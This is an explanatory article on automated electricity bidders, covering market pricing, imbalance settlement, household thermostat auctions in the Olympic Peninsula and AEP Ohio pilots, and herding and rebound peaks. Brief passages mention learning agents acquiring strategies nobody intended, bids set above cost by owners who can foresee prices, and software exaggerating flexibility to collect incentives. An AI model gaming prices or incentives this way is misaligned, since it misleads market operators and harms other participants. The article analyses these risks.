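# Automated energy bidders as evidence on AI agents in live markets

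## How electricity is priced and what an automated bidder does

An automated bidder is software that submits bids to an electricity market, or reacts to electricity prices, without a person approving each decision. It runs thermostats, car chargers, home batteries and batteries the size of a power station. Field trials date from 2006, and the practice is now routine in some markets. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) reports in *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) that software makes the vast majority of rebids (changes to offers already submitted) for renewable generators and batteries in Australia.

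Electricity markets are useful for studying what happens when many AI agents act on the same prices. Everyone in a market region faces one price, so a reaction shared by many bidders shows up in that price. Meters record the physical result within minutes, which lets researchers compare each bid with the power that followed. The records cover about twenty years, but most of the software in them is far simpler than a current AI agent. How far a finding applies to current agents depends a good deal on which kind of software produced it.

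### Why supply must equal demand

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations have to produce electricity at the moment someone uses it. The current in European grids alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and this frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

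Grid frequency can vary only slightly. Great Britain's system operator (the body that keeps supply and demand equal on a transmission grid) must keep it within 0.5 Hz of the standard and aims for 0.2 Hz, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*. *System frequency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes how the continental European grid responds to deviations. Reserves start to act at a deviation of 0.02 Hz. Beyond 0.2 Hz, protection equipment begins to disconnect networks and plants, and below 47.5 Hz there is an outage. The fastest reserves deliver within 30 seconds, a second automatic reserve takes over within five minutes, and operators can call on a manual reserve after 15 minutes.

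Markets use prices to balance most electricity supply and demand in advance. Reserves are expensive and limited, so they cover only the remaining imbalance.

### One price from three offers

Suppose a region needs 250 megawatts (MW) and three sellers make offers, priced per megawatt-hour (MWh).

| Seller | Offers | Asks at least | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 100 MW | €5 | 100 MW |
| Coal plant | 120 MW | €60 | 120 MW |
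| Gas plant | 100 MW | €110 | 30 MW |

The market operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they meet demand. The gas plant is the last one needed, so its €110 offer sets the price for all three plants, including the wind farm, whose offer was €5. Bundesnetzagentur's *This is how the electricity market works* explains that the price is just high enough for the most expensive running plant to operate economically, and that the cheaper plants earn a higher return.

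A single price also gives sellers a reason to offer at cost, as *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a chapter of staff research at the Australian Energy Market Commission, explains. A seller who offers at cost still receives the clearing price when that price is higher. Asking for more would then gain the seller nothing, and would lose a profitable sale whenever the clearing price fell between the seller's cost and the offer.

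According to the chapter, the argument holds only if sellers can neither predict their competitors' offers nor collude to set them. If the example also included a 40 MW battery whose owner was willing to sell at €50, an offer at that price would displace the gas plant altogether. The coal plant would set the price at €60, and the owner would earn 40 × 60 = €2,400 an hour. If the owner asked for €105 instead, the battery would supply only the last 30 MW but would set the price itself, and the owner would earn 30 × 105 = €3,150 an hour. So an owner who can foresee the other offers has a reason to ask for more than cost. Even the €50 offer would nearly halve the price that made selling attractive, which is a problem for any software that assumes its own offers don't affect the price.

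Australia runs this auction every five minutes. Each seller fixes ten price bands the night before and can then move quantities between the bands almost until the operator runs the calculation. Since October 2021, sellers have been paid the price for the five-minute interval in which they deliver, according to Open Electricity's *Overview of the NEM Spot Market*. Australian bidding software affects the price mostly by shifting megawatts from one band to another.

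### From the day before to the moment of delivery

In Europe, firms can hedge years ahead with long-term contracts, but the main reference price comes from the day-ahead auction, which takes bids until midday for electricity delivered the next day. According to SDAC (2025), the body that couples the national auctions, this auction has priced every quarter-hour separately since 1 October 2025. Before that, the German products were hourly.

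When forecasts later change, for example because clouds arrive early or a plant breaks down, firms correct their positions by trading with one another on the intraday market. How late they can do this depends on the country. In Germany, trading continues until 30 minutes before delivery, or five minutes before within a single control area. Swedish firms have to stop an hour before delivery, as Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) report in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, a review for the Swedish research body Energiforsk.

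Once trading closes, each firm has a schedule, and any difference between the schedule and what the firm produces or consumes is its imbalance. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, explains in *Balancing markets* that it activates reserves when the whole system is out of balance, and that the highest activated bid sets the price of balancing energy. The three-offer auction set its price the same way. The balancing energy price is usually also the imbalance price, at which TenneT settles every firm's imbalance for the quarter-hour.

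Where one price applies to deviations in both directions, a simple formula gives the payment:

payment to the firm = (energy delivered − energy scheduled) × imbalance price

Imbalance prices pay market participants for deviating from their schedules in the direction the system needs and charge them for deviating in the other direction. Tolstrup and her co-authors report that Belgian imbalance prices can reach about €400 per MWh when the system is short of power and −€200 when it has a surplus. If the price for a quarter-hour is €400, a generator that delivers 2 MWh more than it scheduled receives €800, and one that delivers 2 MWh less pays €800. If the price is −€200, a generator that delivers 2 MWh more than it scheduled pays €400, and a factory that uses 2 MWh more than planned receives €400.

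A firm that can see whether the grid has too much or too little power may deliberately depart from its schedule to earn the imbalance price, a practice called passive balancing. TenneT encourages this and publishes live prices and activated volumes. Tolstrup and colleagues write that it is worthwhile for the firm if the expected gain exceeds the cost of acting plus a risk premium and any expected penalties. The grid benefits because plants and batteries outside the formal reserve market help balance it, often at lower cost. However, the operator gives up some control, and if too many firms respond, they can overcorrect the imbalance.

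Belgium's experience shows how strongly the pricing rule affects firms' behaviour. Until 2012 its system operator, Elia, used dual pricing, which paid firms less for reducing the system's imbalance than it charged them for adding to it. A firm with a surplus when the system was short received only 92 per cent of the market price. Firms that had been helping often went back to their own schedules during severe shortages, which made the shortages worse. Elia switched to a single price in January 2012. By the middle of that year, greenhouse owners with small heat-and-power plants had begun to follow the live imbalance price, and they provided up to 200 MW of support. Elia had not planned this. It later changed its contracts so that larger firms could take part, but only firms with physical plant may do so, and Elia can order them back to schedule. Germany does not formally allow passive balancing,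 yet Tolstrup and colleagues see strong indications that German firms do it, because they can earn money from it under a single price.

TenneT sometimes has to activate reserves in both directions within the same quarter-hour. Under Dutch rules, two prices then apply. Firms with a shortfall pay the upward price, and firms with a surplus settle at the downward price. A firm that bets by supplying extra power to a short system can therefore end up with the low price if the system swings into surplus before the quarter-hour ends.

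### Demand response and transactive energy

Households and factories can also take part in this balancing through demand response, which means changing their electricity use in reaction to a price or to a request from a utility or grid operator. In *A New Definition of Demand Response in the Distributed Energy Resource Era*, Mathieu, Verbič and colleagues (2024) compared sixteen official and industry definitions and found that they differed on basic points. Several North American ones counted only reductions in use. They propose a definition that covers any voluntary, active and temporary adjustment, up or down, by equipment on the customer's side of the meter in response to a signal.

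In transactive energy, devices coordinate by trading or by responding to prices at short intervals, without commands from a central controller. The GridWise Architecture Council's *GridWise Transactive Energy Framework* (2019), the standard reference, defines it as a system of economic and control mechanisms that balances supply and demand "using value as a key operational parameter". According to the framework, the trading parties will usually be automated systems, with humans occasionally in the loop.

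An air conditioner that a utility switches off by radio is demand response but not transactive energy. A thermostat that bids in a local five-minute auction is both. A grid battery that trades for its owner can fit the council's broad definition of transactive energy, but it is not demand response as Mathieu and colleagues define it, because it is not behind a customer's meter.

The behaviour of automated bidders depends most on whether information flows one way or both ways. A utility that only broadcasts a price has to guess how much demand will change, and Mathieu and colleagues warn that as more flexible devices join, the guess gets harder and synchronised reactions become more likely. Bids remove some of the guesswork because they show how much demand will respond at each price before the auction sets one. Bids alone do not make the arrangement stable. The council's framework requires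 designers to demonstrate stability, although it states that no public benchmarks for it existed.

### Three kinds of automated bidder

The simplest bidder needs no forecast and follows a fixed rule with price thresholds, such as charging the battery below €40, discharging it above €150, and otherwise waiting. The greenhouse owners followed this type of rule when they responded to the imbalance price, whether a controller or a person at a screen carried it out. A fixed rule is easy to audit, and the AER asks firms in its guidance to keep a record of the triggers and thresholds behind each automated rebid. A fixed rule is also easy to anticipate, and a thousand devices with the same threshold will act at the same instant.

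An optimiser works from forecasts. Given a predicted price p(t) for each coming interval, it chooses the energy to charge, c(t), and to discharge, d(t), so as to maximise

Σ [ p(t) × (d(t) − c(t)) − k × d(t) ]

where k is the cost of battery wear per unit discharged. Constraints keep the stored energy between zero and full and the power within the limits of the equipment. Most such systems carry out only the first step of the plan, take in new data and solve the problem again, a procedure that engineers call model predictive control.

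Suppose a full battery can discharge for one hour, and the forecast prices for the next three hours are €120, €300 and €90. A rule that sells whenever the price is above €100 sells immediately for €120, while an optimiser waits to sell for €300. If the spike never comes, the rule earns more, so the optimiser's performance depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Several optimisers with similar forecasts will also tend to sell in the same hour.

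Optimisers are in wide commercial use. Fluence (2026), a storage company that supplies one of Australia's most widely adopted bidding systems, told the AER that its software predicts prices with machine learning and then optimises bids within constraints set by market rules, the physical plant and the customer's strategy. The system rebids every five minutes when conditions warrant it. Such a product uses machine learning for the forecast, while people still specify the objective and the limits.

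A learning agent develops its own strategy through training. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the software tries actions, receives a reward such as profit, and adjusts to make rewarded actions more likely. The developer chooses the reward and training data but does not write the strategy, so the agent may learn conduct that nobody intended. Competition authorities worry most about this kind of bidder, though it has the least evidence of use in live electricity markets.

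Fluence says that Australian bidding systems do not use reinforcement learning, and calls it impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably enforce limits such as warranty terms. Fluence had a commercial interest in this claim, because it was arguing against new disclosure rules at the time. Its technical objection is also weakened by the fact that a developer can filter out forbidden actions before they reach the battery. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (2026) tests an agent with such safeguards. Its results give a better reason to believe that bidding systems do not use reinforcement learning, because across five training runs the agent still scored below a predictive controller with the same information. *MARS-DA* (2026), a study of bidding by several learning agents, adds that most existing methods learn a fixed policy,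 which then struggles when market conditions shift. Firms with a working optimiser have therefore had little reason to replace it.

This does not rule out that a trading company is running a learning agent without disclosing it, and regulators are not sure either. In March 2026 the AER asked the industry how it uses AI in bidding and called the matter an emerging issue. For now, live electricity markets provide evidence mainly about fixed rules and optimisers, and most of what researchers know about learning bidders in these markets comes from simulation. The distinction between learning agents and fixed rules is not sharp, because an agent that stops learning before it starts trading behaves like a fixed rule, though one too complicated for a person to have written.

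## How household devices bid, and what the field pilots found

In 2006 and 2007, thermostats in Washington State bought electricity in an auction that ran every five minutes. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had set up the Olympic Peninsula project to find out whether prices could keep local demand within the capacity of a power line. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) explain in the final report, *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, that few transmission lines supplied the peninsula, its population was growing, and the regional grid operator, Bonneville Power Administration, was looking for alternatives to building more lines.

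Both buyers and sellers submitted bids, an arrangement economists call a double auction. *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* (Chassin and Kiesling, 2008) reports that nobody had tested one in retail electricity before.

The project recruited 112 homes, short of its target of 200, and divided them into four groups of similar size. One group paid a fixed price of 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Another paid time-of-use prices, which were about three times as high in peak hours as at other times. A control group got the equipment but no experimental price. Only the fourth group, about 30 homes, paid the auction price and had thermostats that submitted bids. A laboratory office building, five municipal water pumps and several generators also took part.

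Households kept paying their ordinary utility bills. The project gave each household outside the control group a cash account, deducted the cost of its electricity at the experimental price, and paid out the remainder every quarter. The account balance could not fall below zero.

### From room temperature to a bid

The thermostats followed a fixed rule and made no forecast. For an air conditioner, the rule was

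bid = average price + (room temperature − desired temperature) × k × σ / |limit temperature − desired temperature|

The average price and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely prices vary, come from the previous 24 hours of the auction. The limit temperature is the warmest the resident will accept. The factor k sets how steeply the bid rises as the room warms, so that at the limit temperature the bid is k standard deviations above the average price. If the room is cooler than desired, the bid falls below the average. For heating the direction reverses, so a cold room produces a high bid.

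Suppose the average price is 6 cents and the standard deviation is 2 cents. A resident wants 72°F (22°C), will accept 77°F, and has chosen a setting with k = 2. The room is at 74.5°F, halfway between the two. The bid is 6 + 2.5 × 2 × 2 / 5 = 8 cents.

Residents never saw k. They chose a desired temperature and one of several named settings, each of which stood for a value of k and a temperature range. In the room just described, the settings would have produced these bids:

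| Comfort setting | k | Limit above desired temperature | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum economy | 1 | 10°F | 6.5 cents |
| Balanced economy | 2 | 10°F | 7 cents |
| Comfortable economy | 3 | 10°F | 7.5 cents |
| Economical comfort | 1 | 5°F | 7 cents |
| Balanced comfort | 2 | 5°F | 8 cents |
| Maximum comfort | 3 | 5°F | 9 cents |

Another setting turned off the response to price. As long as rooms and settings differ, so do the bids, and a rising price switches devices off a few at a time, whereas a shared threshold would switch them all off at once.

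The formula compares each price with prices from the day before, so nobody has to decide what counts as expensive. If wholesale prices double and stay there, the thermostats adjust within a day. Using the previous day's prices as the baseline later caused problems in Ohio.

### Clearing the auction against the feeder limit

A feeder is the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. The feeder was the main source of supply in the project's auction. Its energy was offered at the regional wholesale price plus a small premium, up to a capacity limit that the project team chose. Offers from generators were priced higher. For equipment that could not respond to prices, such as lights and refrigerators, the software bid $9,999 per megawatt-hour, which in practice meant buying at any price.

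Suppose the feeder is limited to 500 kilowatts (kW), wholesale energy costs 5 cents, and equipment that does not bid is using 480 kW. Ten air conditioners of 4 kW each bid between 5.5 and 10 cents, in steps of half a cent. At 5 cents all ten would run and the feeder would carry 520 kW. It has room for only five, so the price rises to between 7.5 and 8 cents, and only the five that bid 8 cents or more run.

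The software then sent out the price, and each thermostat converted it into a new set point:

new set point = desired temperature + (auction price − average price) × |limit temperature − desired temperature| / (k × σ)

At an auction price of 7.8 cents, the thermostat in the example moves its set point to 72 + 1.8 × 5 / 4 = 74.25°F. The room is slightly warmer than that, so the air conditioner runs. At 8.5 cents, the set point would be just over 75°F and the air conditioner would stay off. The second formula is the first one solved for temperature, so a device runs only if its bid exceeds the price, and it needs no separate command.

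Five minutes later the process repeats. Air conditioners in rooms that were just cooled now bid less, and the others bid more, so the devices take turns. The project chose five-minute intervals because heaters and air conditioners already switch on and off on roughly that timescale.

When demand is below the limit, the price stays at the wholesale level and the load varies. Once demand reaches the limit, the load stays constant and the price varies, because the price now determines which devices run. If the price rises enough to start a generator, the generator's cost sets the price, and the load can vary again.

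The water heaters had no thermometer that the system could read, so they submitted no bids. Instead, when the price rose above its average, each heater switched off with a probability that depended on the price and the owner's setting. On the middle setting, a price one standard deviation above average gave a 34 per cent chance of switching off. The software drew a random number to decide, so heaters with identical settings did not all act together.

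The water pumps bid according to the water level in their reservoirs, and the utility allowed the software to use only the top three feet. A generator's offer included the cost of starting it. Once the generator was running, its offer fell almost to zero for the first few intervals so that the auction would not immediately shut it down.

The bidding was less decentralised than the design suggests. IBM's software calculated the thermostats' bids centrally, and the thermostats themselves were ordinary commercial models.

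### What the Olympic Peninsula project measured

The feeder limit was 1,500 kW from April to late September 2006, and demand never approached it. The team then cut the limit to 500 kW until 8 December and raised it to 750 kW for the rest of the winter.

In more than 100,000 auctions, the feeder exceeded its limit once. For five minutes in the autumn, the demand that could not respond was greater than all the supply on offer, and the feeder carried 520 kW.

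This is a good record, though part of it comes from how the project calculated load. The calculation left out any meter that failed to report in the five minutes before an auction. On average, between 20 and 45 per cent of the expected readings were missing, depending on the group. The homes with missing readings were still using electricity, so the group's true demand must often have been higher than the figure the auction kept under the limit.

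Generators also played a large part in meeting demand under the 500 kW limit. The auction at times supplied as much as 901 kW, and everything above 500 kW came from generators. Except for one 30 kW microturbine, the generators that sold into the auction were simulated. The two real diesel generators took part as buyers, which could withdraw when the price was high by taking the laboratory's buildings off the grid. By comparison, the project could control only about 75 kW in the price-responsive homes.

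Hammerstrom and colleagues used the recorded bids to estimate how far peaks fell. They could infer the state of the room from each bid, then calculate whether the device would have run at the average price.

| Feeder limit | Change in peak demand | Average weekly cut in peak feeder imports, generators included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kW (April–September) | about 5% higher | not estimated |
| 500 kW (September–December) | up to 20% lower | 29.7% |
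| 750 kW (December–March) | about 5% lower | 19.0% |

When the limit had no effect (first row), peak demand was 5 per cent higher than the calculation predicted, and the project could not explain why. The 5 per cent reduction under the 750 kW limit (third row) is no larger than that unexplained gap, so it could be error. The 20 per cent reduction under the tight limit is much harder to attribute to error.

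Chassin and Kiesling give a reduction of 15 to 17 per cent for the real-time homes, also relative to a calculated baseline. In a direct comparison of the groups, however, time-of-use prices cut the ordinary daily peaks of whole homes more than real-time prices did, and the shift in heating was too small to visibly change the overall demand curve of the real-time homes. Hammerstrom and colleagues answer that real-time prices have an effect only when the feeder is short of capacity, so an average over all days hides it. That is plausible, but they also concede that the groups were too small for a more direct comparison of peaks.

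### Strain, rebound and flickering prices

The auction worked best in mild weather. In late October 2006, it held demand at the limit for hours at a time. In the cold first week of December, when reducing demand on the feeder mattered most, few rooms were warm enough to delay heating, and demand stayed close to what it would have been without the auction.

On Friday of that week the team raised the limit from 500 to 750 kW. Demand immediately rose above the baseline prediction and stayed there for nearly half a day, as the heaters caught up on postponed heating. This rebound occurred because a single change released every waiting device at once.

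The price moved back and forth, although the project report contains no finding that the load itself did. Whirlpool, the appliance maker, had fitted about 50 clothes dryers with a display that warned of high prices. Its engineer wrote that the price sometimes crossed the warning threshold many times in quick succession, so by the time someone reacted, it would have changed again. Whirlpool suggested that each warning should last a minimum time, perhaps 30 minutes. The thermostats could easily follow such a price because they needed no human attention.

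The thermostats also pre-heated homes before the morning peak, although nobody had programmed them to. Prices were lowest in the early morning, and the formula called for more heat whenever the price was below average. Engineers use pre-heating to soften rebounds, and Chassin and Kiesling found it encouraging that a market produced it without a forecast.

However, during the 500 kW period, the real-time homes used 14.2 kWh a day for heating and cooling, compared with a calculated 12.2 kWh at average prices. Their average heating and cooling peak rose from 0.8 to 0.9 kW in that period and from 0.4 to 0.7 kW in the unconstrained period. The extra demand came when the feeder had spare capacity, but many more such homes could have created a new peak in those hours. Some residents who had chosen an optional setting that allowed extra heating at low prices complained of waking up in overheated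 houses on winter nights.

### Who saved money, and why

Compared with the control group, the fixed-price homes saved about 2 per cent, the time-of-use homes 30 per cent and the real-time homes 27 per cent. These savings existed only in the project's accounts, and they don't show how much households gained by responding to prices.

Real-time customers paid an average of 4.9 cents per kWh, which Chassin and Kiesling take as a sign that these customers had moved their consumption to cheaper hours. But the wholesale price was close to 5 cents most of the time, and the auction price usually followed it. Even a household that ignored the price would have paid far less than 8.1 cents in most hours. Hammerstrom and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of the price estimates behind the contracts was wrong, because the real-time price should have exceeded the fixed price in winter and never did.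 Some of the 27 per cent therefore probably reflects a cheap tariff.

The homes on real-time prices used almost exactly as much energy as the control group, while the time-of-use homes used about a third less. After adjusting for weather and other factors, Chassin and Kiesling estimated that the time-of-use group used 20 per cent less than the fixed-price group.

Residents mostly left the equipment alone. In the final survey, 55 per cent could not remember which type of contract they had. Most real-time thermostats stayed on the balanced setting that the project had assigned to all of them at the start, and 22 per cent of the recorded settings did not respond to prices at all. After an early fault in the water heater controls, annoyed owners blocked any control of their heaters, and they did not try the more economical settings again even after the project had fixed the problem.

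The pump operators had doubts too, fearing that the software would let the reservoirs run low. The two sides worked out the three-foot rule after a first telephone meeting, and later calls dealt mainly with whether the controls were working as agreed. The utility's adviser thought the operators might well have disabled the controls early on if a colleague inside the utility had not argued for the project.

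### Ohio: real feeders and real bills

AEP Ohio, an electricity company, brought the same design into everyday service through its gridSMART project, which ran a separate five-minute auction on each of four working feeders. *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis* (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014) studied 192 participating homes from June to September 2013. Only air conditioners bid. Their thermostats used the same form of bid formula as the Olympic project, again based on the average and standard deviation of prices over the past 24 hours. The base price followed the five-minute price in PJM, the regional wholesale market.

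The households paid real bills under a tariff that the state regulator had approved. According to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014), the company also promised that no household's annual bill would be higher than it would have been under the flat rate.

The tariff addressed an unfairness in local auctions. When a feeder reaches its limit, the price rises for the homes that bid, even though the utility's costs have not changed and the flexible homes are helping to relieve it. AEP Ohio therefore refunded the difference between the auction price and the base price. It also paid an incentive to homes whose bids fell between the two prices, which would have run their air conditioners at the base price but held off at the auction price.

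These homes never caused a capacity shortage on the feeders, so the operators created shortages by lowering the limit in the software. They did this 96 times, usually for two hours. About 2,000 households shared the four feeders, and normal swings in the other households' demand were larger than all the load the participants could switch off. To be sure of triggering a response, the operators set the limit 10 per cent below the current load. Widergren and colleagues give the example of a feeder carrying 3 MW, of which 100 kW can respond. The new limit would be 2.7 MW, and the air conditioners could not close the 300 kW gap even if they all stopped. The events therefore showed how homes react to a very high price, but not whether an auction would hold a real feeder to its limit.

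### The price memory problem

The artificial shortages had a side effect that lasted into the next day. Suppose the price is normally 4 cents and an event holds it at 100 cents, or $1,000 per MWh, for two hours. The 24-hour average rises to 12 cents and the standard deviation to about 26.5 cents. The next morning, the normal price of 4 cents is below the average, so with the Olympic formula, k = 2 and a range of five degrees on either side, the thermostat moves its set point 0.75°F below the desired temperature. If the price then rises by half, to 6 cents, the set point hardly moves and stays below the desired temperature. Before the event, with a typical standard deviation of 1 cent, the same rise would have moved the set point up by the full five degrees.

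On days after events, the Ohio homes were colder than their residents had asked for and reacted less to ordinary changes in the wholesale price. Each thermostat was following its rule correctly, but the designers had assumed that the previous day's prices would be a fair guide to what is normal. Their own experiments made that assumption false on most days of the summer.

Excess cooling complicates the main result. Widergren and colleagues excluded days with events and days with too little data, which left 50 of 122. On those 50 days, participants used 1.9 per cent more energy than the comparison group, and the wholesale cost of their electricity was 0.7 per cent higher. The analysts estimated that without the excess cooling, participants' energy use would have been 5.3 per cent lower than the comparison group's, and their wholesale cost 5.0 per cent lower.

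The sign of the result therefore depends on the correction, which assumes that homes would otherwise have stayed at their desired temperature on average. The analysts write that the method needs further study, and they did not calculate its error. Their simulation of the same homes gave savings of only 1.2 per cent in energy and 2.5 per cent in wholesale cost. The corrected energy saving is more than four times the simulated one, although the analysts describe the two sets of figures as very similar. The smaller, simulated savings seem safer to rely on.

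The analysts estimated the comparison group from the 2010 meter data of about 11,800 homes. They selected the homes whose consumption was most like the participants', then adjusted the result statistically because the peaks still did not match.

Participants' bills were about 5 per cent lower than the comparison group's, although they used slightly more energy. Part of the saving came from incentive payments for the 96 events, which were more frequent than a utility would normally call.

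### How long a response lasts

No peak reduction in Ohio was large enough to measure on a feeder, so the published figures come from simulations calibrated with data from the homes. If 35 per cent of households took part, peak demand would fall by about 5 per cent during a system-wide shortage of three and a half hours, and by nearly 8 per cent during a two-hour peak on a single feeder. The analysts call this in some ways a best case, because the simulated operator knew the timing and height of the peak in advance.

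Air conditioners can only postpone cooling. In the simulation of the longer shortage, the reduction in demand began to fade after about two and a half hours, as one room after another reached its temperature limit. After four hours, demand was nearly back to where it would have been without the shortage, apart from a small lasting saving from the warmer set points. Demand rebounded when the shortage ended, by a large amount if that happened during the peak but only slightly if the end was well timed in the evening. Most devices returned to normal operation only at about 10 p.m., seven hours after the event began.

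Participants were also more likely to override their thermostats during longer events. Four per cent did so at some point during the two-hour events, compared with 10 per cent during the four-hour events.

Each bid stated how much power the air conditioner would draw, based on the installer's estimate, but the metered draw was generally higher. When bids understate demand, the auction lets too many devices run for the available capacity. This made no practical difference with 192 homes, but it would matter on a feeder where bidding devices made up most of the load.

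### The Pacific Northwest: signals about the future

Both auctions settled one five-minute interval at a time. A thermostat that receives only the current price cannot prepare for an expensive afternoon except by accident, as happened on the Olympic Peninsula. The Pacific Northwest demonstration, which involved 11 utilities in five states, was meant to supply the missing information. Greentech Media's *Results From the World's Biggest Transactive Energy Test* names the inclusion of future responses as a key difference from the two earlier projects.

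The network was also more complicated than a feeder, which is a single path and needs only one limit and one price. Across a region, power reaches most places by several routes, and a shortage on one line affects different places differently. According to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016), the designers divided the grid into nodes that acted every five minutes and could exchange signals only with neighbours connected to them by power lines.

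The team told Greentech Media that, with the data available, the signal correctly represented the types of change on the grid, and that each utility's node recommended "the correct type of load changes for the circumstance". This shows that the signal gave the right kind of advice, which is a much weaker finding than a measured change in demand. The Olympic project measured simpler signals, but it could track how the heaters responded to them.

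### What the pilots could not test

The Olympic Peninsula homes were in and around two towns in Washington, with a few more in Gresham, Oregon. They did not share a feeder, but the software added up their demand as if one line supplied them all. Demand above this virtual feeder's limit did not overload a real line, so the project could test the auction but not its effect on voltage or equipment. The Ohio pilot used real feeders but had too few participants to relieve them.

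Neither group of homes could move the wholesale price. The Olympic Peninsula project used the previous day's regional prices, because current ones became available only a day later, so bids could not affect them. In Ohio the price was live, but 192 air conditioners are too few to matter in a market as large as PJM. Bids did affect the local price when a feeder limit applied, but otherwise the thermostats responded to a price they could not change. The pilots therefore provide almost no evidence on what happens when a large share of a market's demand follows the same signal.

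A later simulation study by PNNL fills part of this gap. In the simulation, a local market operator collects bids from household devices, clears them against the limits of the local network and a forecast of the wholesale price, and then bids the resulting quantities into the wholesale market. Household demand can therefore change the price households face. The model still relies on assumptions about how households behave.

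These pilots were much smaller than a useful programme would need to be. A consultant writing from Bonneville's point of view said in a statement printed in the Olympic report that demand response would have to approach several hundred megawatts before it could help much in running a system the size of Bonneville's. At roughly 1 kW per home, that would take several hundred thousand homes. The consultant also asked how quickly such a programme would decline as people moved house, replaced appliances or lost interest, and a single year was too short to find out.

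The pilots also did not test competition between different kinds of software. In each auction, all the thermostats used one formula, which the project had written to bid honestly based on the state of the room. No household could install a program that bid low to bring the price down or exaggerated its flexibility to collect incentives, even though Ohio's payment for cutting electricity use would have rewarded such exaggeration. Participants also had little to lose, because the Olympic accounts could not fall below zero and AEP Ohio guaranteed the annual bill. A commercial bidder with its own objective and its own money at risk would face quite different incentives.

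## Herding and rebound peaks

An electricity network could not supply every appliance in a town at once, but it normally does not have to, because households use their appliances at different times. Suppose 10,000 air conditioners draw 3 kW each and run half the time, independently. On average, 5,000 run at any moment and draw 15 MW. The number running has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so the load stays within about 0.3 MW of 15 MW 95 per cent of the time.

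If a utility switches off all 10,000 units for two hours on a hot afternoon, every room warms past its set point. When the curtailment ends, the units may all start together and draw 30 MW. Each unit still draws only 3 kW, but the total load doubles because the units no longer run at different times. The load stays high until the rooms have cooled and the units drift out of step again.

An old rule for choosing the size of a transformer, the last piece of equipment before the homes it supplies, shows how much this variety is worth. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, take it from work that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964:

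capacity needed = sum over all households of (average peak demand + λ × K × σ)

Here σ measures how much a household's demand varies, K measures how closely its variations coincide with the whole group's, and λ is a safety margin. A car charger raises σ because it can draw 5 to 12 kW in a home that otherwise peaks at about 5 kW. A shared price signal can raise K through herding, in which many bidders make the same move at the same time because they receive the same signal and use similar rules.

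### What starts devices together

A rebound peak is a surge in demand when postponed electricity use happens all at once. It typically follows the end of a curtailment, as when the Olympic Peninsula project relaxed its feeder limit. Companies that run smart-thermostat programmes call it snapback. Canary Media's *Fine-tuning how homes can help the grid as 'virtual power plants'* describes a typical event, in which the operator cools homes in advance and then raises the temperature settings at the peak. The reduction in demand is largest in the first hour, then fades, and snapback follows.

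The start of a cheap period has a similar effect without any curtailment. If a tariff becomes cheaper at 10 p.m., car owners can set an app to start charging then, and cars that came home at different times all start charging in the same minute. However, the network operator knows the time in advance.

When many devices share a price threshold, such as a fixed rule to charge below €40, they can all respond at once. The price can cross the threshold at any hour, so the network operator may have no warning.

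### A measured peak: car charging in Alberta

Bailey and colleagues measured the effect of a cheap period in a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, from April to December 2023. In July they divided the cars at random. Sixty-two stayed on a flat rate as controls. The owners of 70 others earned 3.5 Canadian cents for every kWh they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., which cut the variable part of their price by about 19 per cent. The owners of the remaining 70 earned the same reward at any hour, but software scheduled their cars' charging in groups to keep each group within a power limit.

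Too few people in Alberta own electric cars to overload many real transformers. The researchers therefore put the cars into groups of ten, as if each group shared a transformer, and gave every group a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW each day. They added a typical household load to the recorded charging and calculated how far the total exceeded the capacity.

| Result | Time-of-use reward | Scheduled by software |
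|---|---|---|
| Overload in expensive hours | down 70% | down 66% |
| Overload in cheap hours | up 133% | no significant change |
| Average maximum demand, compared with control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |

The time-of-use reward increased charging in cheap hours by 54 per cent, as utilities want. Cheap and expensive hours each made up half the day, and overload rose only slightly more in the cheap half than it fell in the expensive half. But much of the added overload came in the hours just after 10 p.m., which raised the highest load on each group's transformer, the load a network company has to build for.

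The experiment combines real charging times with hypothetical transformers and hypothetical demand from other appliances. It also puts ten electric cars on one transformer, which is more than most streets have today. The result is therefore good evidence about how owners respond to a cheap period, but weaker evidence about how soon real equipment would fail.

### When a small price change moves a large load

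When a price falls, the size of the response depends on how many devices have a limit between the old price and the new one:

change in load = number of devices × power of each × share of devices with a limit between the two prices

If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents, a 1-cent fall in price starts 1 per cent of the devices. If they all lie between 40 and 41 cents, the same fall can start every device. Two models from statistical physics show how limits can bunch together even when nobody chooses the same one.

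Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million consumers, each with a limit on the price they will accept. All of them see the same price, which varies around an average of 1, and each buys one unit when the price is at or below their limit. A purchase meets the need for a while, so the limit then drops to a random value between zero and its old level. While a consumer waits, the limit has a small chance at each step, typically 1 in 1,000, of rising to a random value between its current level and 1. This fixed, partly random rule is a rough model of tasks such as washing or heating that people can delay but not skip.

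On average, 979 of the million consumers bought at each step, but more than a hundred times as many bought when prices were low. Prices below half the average occurred in 0.14 per cent of steps but accounted for 16 per cent of all purchases. Demand varied more than a thousandfold over a price range of about four standard deviations.

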